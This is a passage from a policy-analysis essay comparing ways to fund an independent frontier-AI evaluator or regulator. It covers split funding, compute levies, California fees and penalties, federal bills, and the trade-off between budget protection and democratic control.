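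Notice periods and reserves also only delay cuts. If A doesn't resume funding and nobody replaces it, the body still has to reduce its spending to $30 million a year. Only a duty to pay or an endowment removes that threat.

### Separate money for separate jobs

On 23 July 2026, nine days after Hassabis published his essay, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. In it, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposed funding different parts of an overseer's work from different sources. Vinh Nguyen used to be chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST.

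Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators with bond issuers that pay for their own ratings. They doubt that a FINRA-style majority of public board members is enough, because those members' own interests can change over time. They would therefore divide the work into three parts and separate their finances:

- **Standards** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the AI industry would pay for them.
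- **Shared testing tools** make results from different evaluators comparable. AI companies would pay for these, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluations** would go to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. The article suggests combining the security expertise of a research organisation such as RAND with the civil rights expertise of a group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

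This design needs much less neutral money. Suppose the $50 million consists of $8 million for standards, $27 million for tools and $15 million for evaluations. Endowing the standards alone would take $200 million at a 4% spending rate. A legislature could instead appropriate the $8 million each year, which is less than CAISI gets now.

It is still unclear who would provide even this smaller sum. Governments want their own AI companies to succeed, and many of the richest new donors own AI shares. Nguyen and colleagues don't name a funder. They also don't say who would pay the evaluators, though they think industry can "fund and staff most of what is missing".

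They want "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence the standards. If that rules out taxes on AI companies, it is probably too strict, because a company can't withhold or direct the money from a tax that goes into the general budget. In July, Senator Mark Warner proposed a new tax regime for data centres, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. If Congress chose to spend the revenue on standards, such a tax could fund them without giving any company influence over them.

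Company money for testing tools can also influence which tests evaluators run, because the tools determine which tests are quick and cheap. If companies build excellent tools for measuring hacking ability and poor ones for detecting deception, evaluators with limited time will probably do more of the first kind of test. A company that helps write the tests can also train its models to pass them. Hassabis wants the standards body to eventually create its own tests, which developers would not see in advance. The same rule could apply here, with companies paying for software and computing while evaluators write the questions.

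Nguyen and colleagues also propose that each agreement cover several years of both funding and access to the company's models, including those it uses only internally, so that "neither can be quietly withdrawn". In the example, A would promise $60 million and three years of access in the same contract, so it would visibly break the contract if it shut evaluators out after a bad result.

This would make leaving embarrassing but not impossible. A court can order A to pay damages more easily than it can make A's engineers cooperate with a test, and no one would learn from the damages whether the model is safe. When the contract ends, A can refuse to renew both the funding and the access, so the body has even more to lose by offending A. Warner's proposal avoids this by legally requiring access before release, whoever pays for the testing.

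### Financing a regulator created by law

Companies' own proposals leave much of this open. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's framework for federal regulation gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the institutions that would assess models.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a self-regulatory organisation that would set its own budget, which a federal supervisor built from CAISI would approve. A compulsory charge on compute providers, the companies that supply computing power, would fund the organisation, and the providers would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum charge as percentages of spending on computing.

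If that spending is $200 billion a year, a charge of 0.025% raises the $50 million. With a minimum rate of 0.02% and a maximum of 0.05%, the budget can range from $40 million to $100 million. If the five AI companies buy 60% of the computing, in proportion to their revenue, A bears about $12 million instead of $20 million.

Thomas argues that this makes the organisation less dependent on any one developer. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft both supply computing power and build AI models. The law would also have to price the computing that a company supplies to itself, or a developer with its own data centres would pay too little. And if the industry's spending on computing halved, the guaranteed minimum would fall from $40 million to $20 million.

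The case for a private organisation depends partly on pay. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. If half of the $50 million went to technical staff, it would pay for 25 such engineers, or roughly 150 people at NIST salaries. Congress could let an ordinary agency charge the industry and pay market salaries, but Thomas doubts that it would. American bank regulators already charge fees and have their own pay scales, though they don't pay engineers anything close to $1 million.

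Because the president can now dismiss the head of almost any federal regulator, Thomas relies on the private organisation's board for independence. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three and serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

But the supervisor would still approve the budget and could veto new board members, so a hostile president could hold the organisation at its minimum income. A Cato Institute article describes a similar shift in finance, where the SEC has gradually taken over decisions that private regulators once made. According to the article, some of that supervision was justified because the private regulators can fine firms and shut them out of a market.

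California's proposed commission would get its money more directly, from companies' registration fees and a yearly assessment. The assessment would be up to 0.5% of a company's California revenue or, in some cases, an amount based on its research spending in the state. At the maximum rate, the five companies would need a combined $10 billion in California revenue to provide $50 million. The state could lend the commission up to $10 million before the fees arrived, and the commission would have to repay it with interest within three years of the first assessments.

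Civil penalties would go into the same fund, and for some violations they could reach 20% of a company's California revenue. If company A earned $4 billion there, a single penalty could be $800 million, which equals 16 years of the commission's budget. Even a fair penalty of that size would look as if the commission had imposed it for the money. FINRA's policy of keeping fines out of its ordinary budget reduces this problem, and California could avoid it completely by sending penalties to the state's general fund.

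Congress has considered a model that relies on both taxpayers and companies. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would move CAISI out of NIST and authorise $100 million a year for it, twice the budget in the example. CAISI would license private auditors to examine developers.

The later FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also relies on licensed private firms. Under the bill, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), these firms would have to report their sources of funding and would lose their licences if a change compromised their independence from the AI industry. Large developers would also hire a separate auditor each year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. The developer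 and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, but the developer would choose the auditor and could pay it.

That leaves the problem that Gujarat's random assignment of auditors was meant to remove. Bullock expects the same problem under a similar Illinois law, but thinks a federal regulator with power over licences and conflicts of interest could prevent it. That regulator would also need steady funding, which an authorisation doesn't guarantee.

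Britain could split the work differently. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, propose an independent regulator for frontier companies and suggest the AI Security Institute might remain a separate source of expertise. A levy could then fund the regulator while taxes continued to pay for the institute's research. But the researchers warn that companies might leave the British market rather than accept rules they don't already follow. If company A left, the other companies' levy bills would rise by two-thirds.

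The strongest objections to these designs concern different parts of the arrangement:

| Design | Who would pay | Who would fix the amount | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Non-industry sources for standards, companies for tools | Not specified | No obvious supplier of neutral money |
| Thomas | Compute providers and their customers | The organisation and its supervisor, within legal limits | A president could squeeze the budget through the supervisor |
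| California commission | The regulated companies | A formula with a legal maximum | The commission would keep the penalties it imposed |
| Great American AI Act draft | Taxpayers for CAISI | Congress | The money would depend on regular votes |

### Can a protected budget stay under democratic control?

Every rule that stops politicians from punishing a body for an unwelcome finding also makes it harder for them to correct a failing body. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) refers to an earlier Examiner article that called self-regulatory organisations opaque, unaccountable bodies with powers that belong in government. The later article still favours such an organisation for AI, because frontier models change faster than ordinary federal rules.

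*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* offers another defence of private regulators: technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and a self-regulatory organisation would replace this with a formal process that outsiders can join. But the companies would probably use the formal process and keep lobbying privately, because they would still have strong reasons to lobby Congress over the organisation's powers and maximum budget.

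One compromise is to let politicians change the budget, but only after a delay. In the example, the legislature could vote to cut the $50 million to $30 million, but the cut would take effect two years later. Politicians angry about a particular report couldn't punish the regulator immediately, and an election might replace some of them before the cut took effect. Voters who wanted a smaller regulator would still get one. However, a determined majority could repeal the law that requires the delay and cut the money at once.
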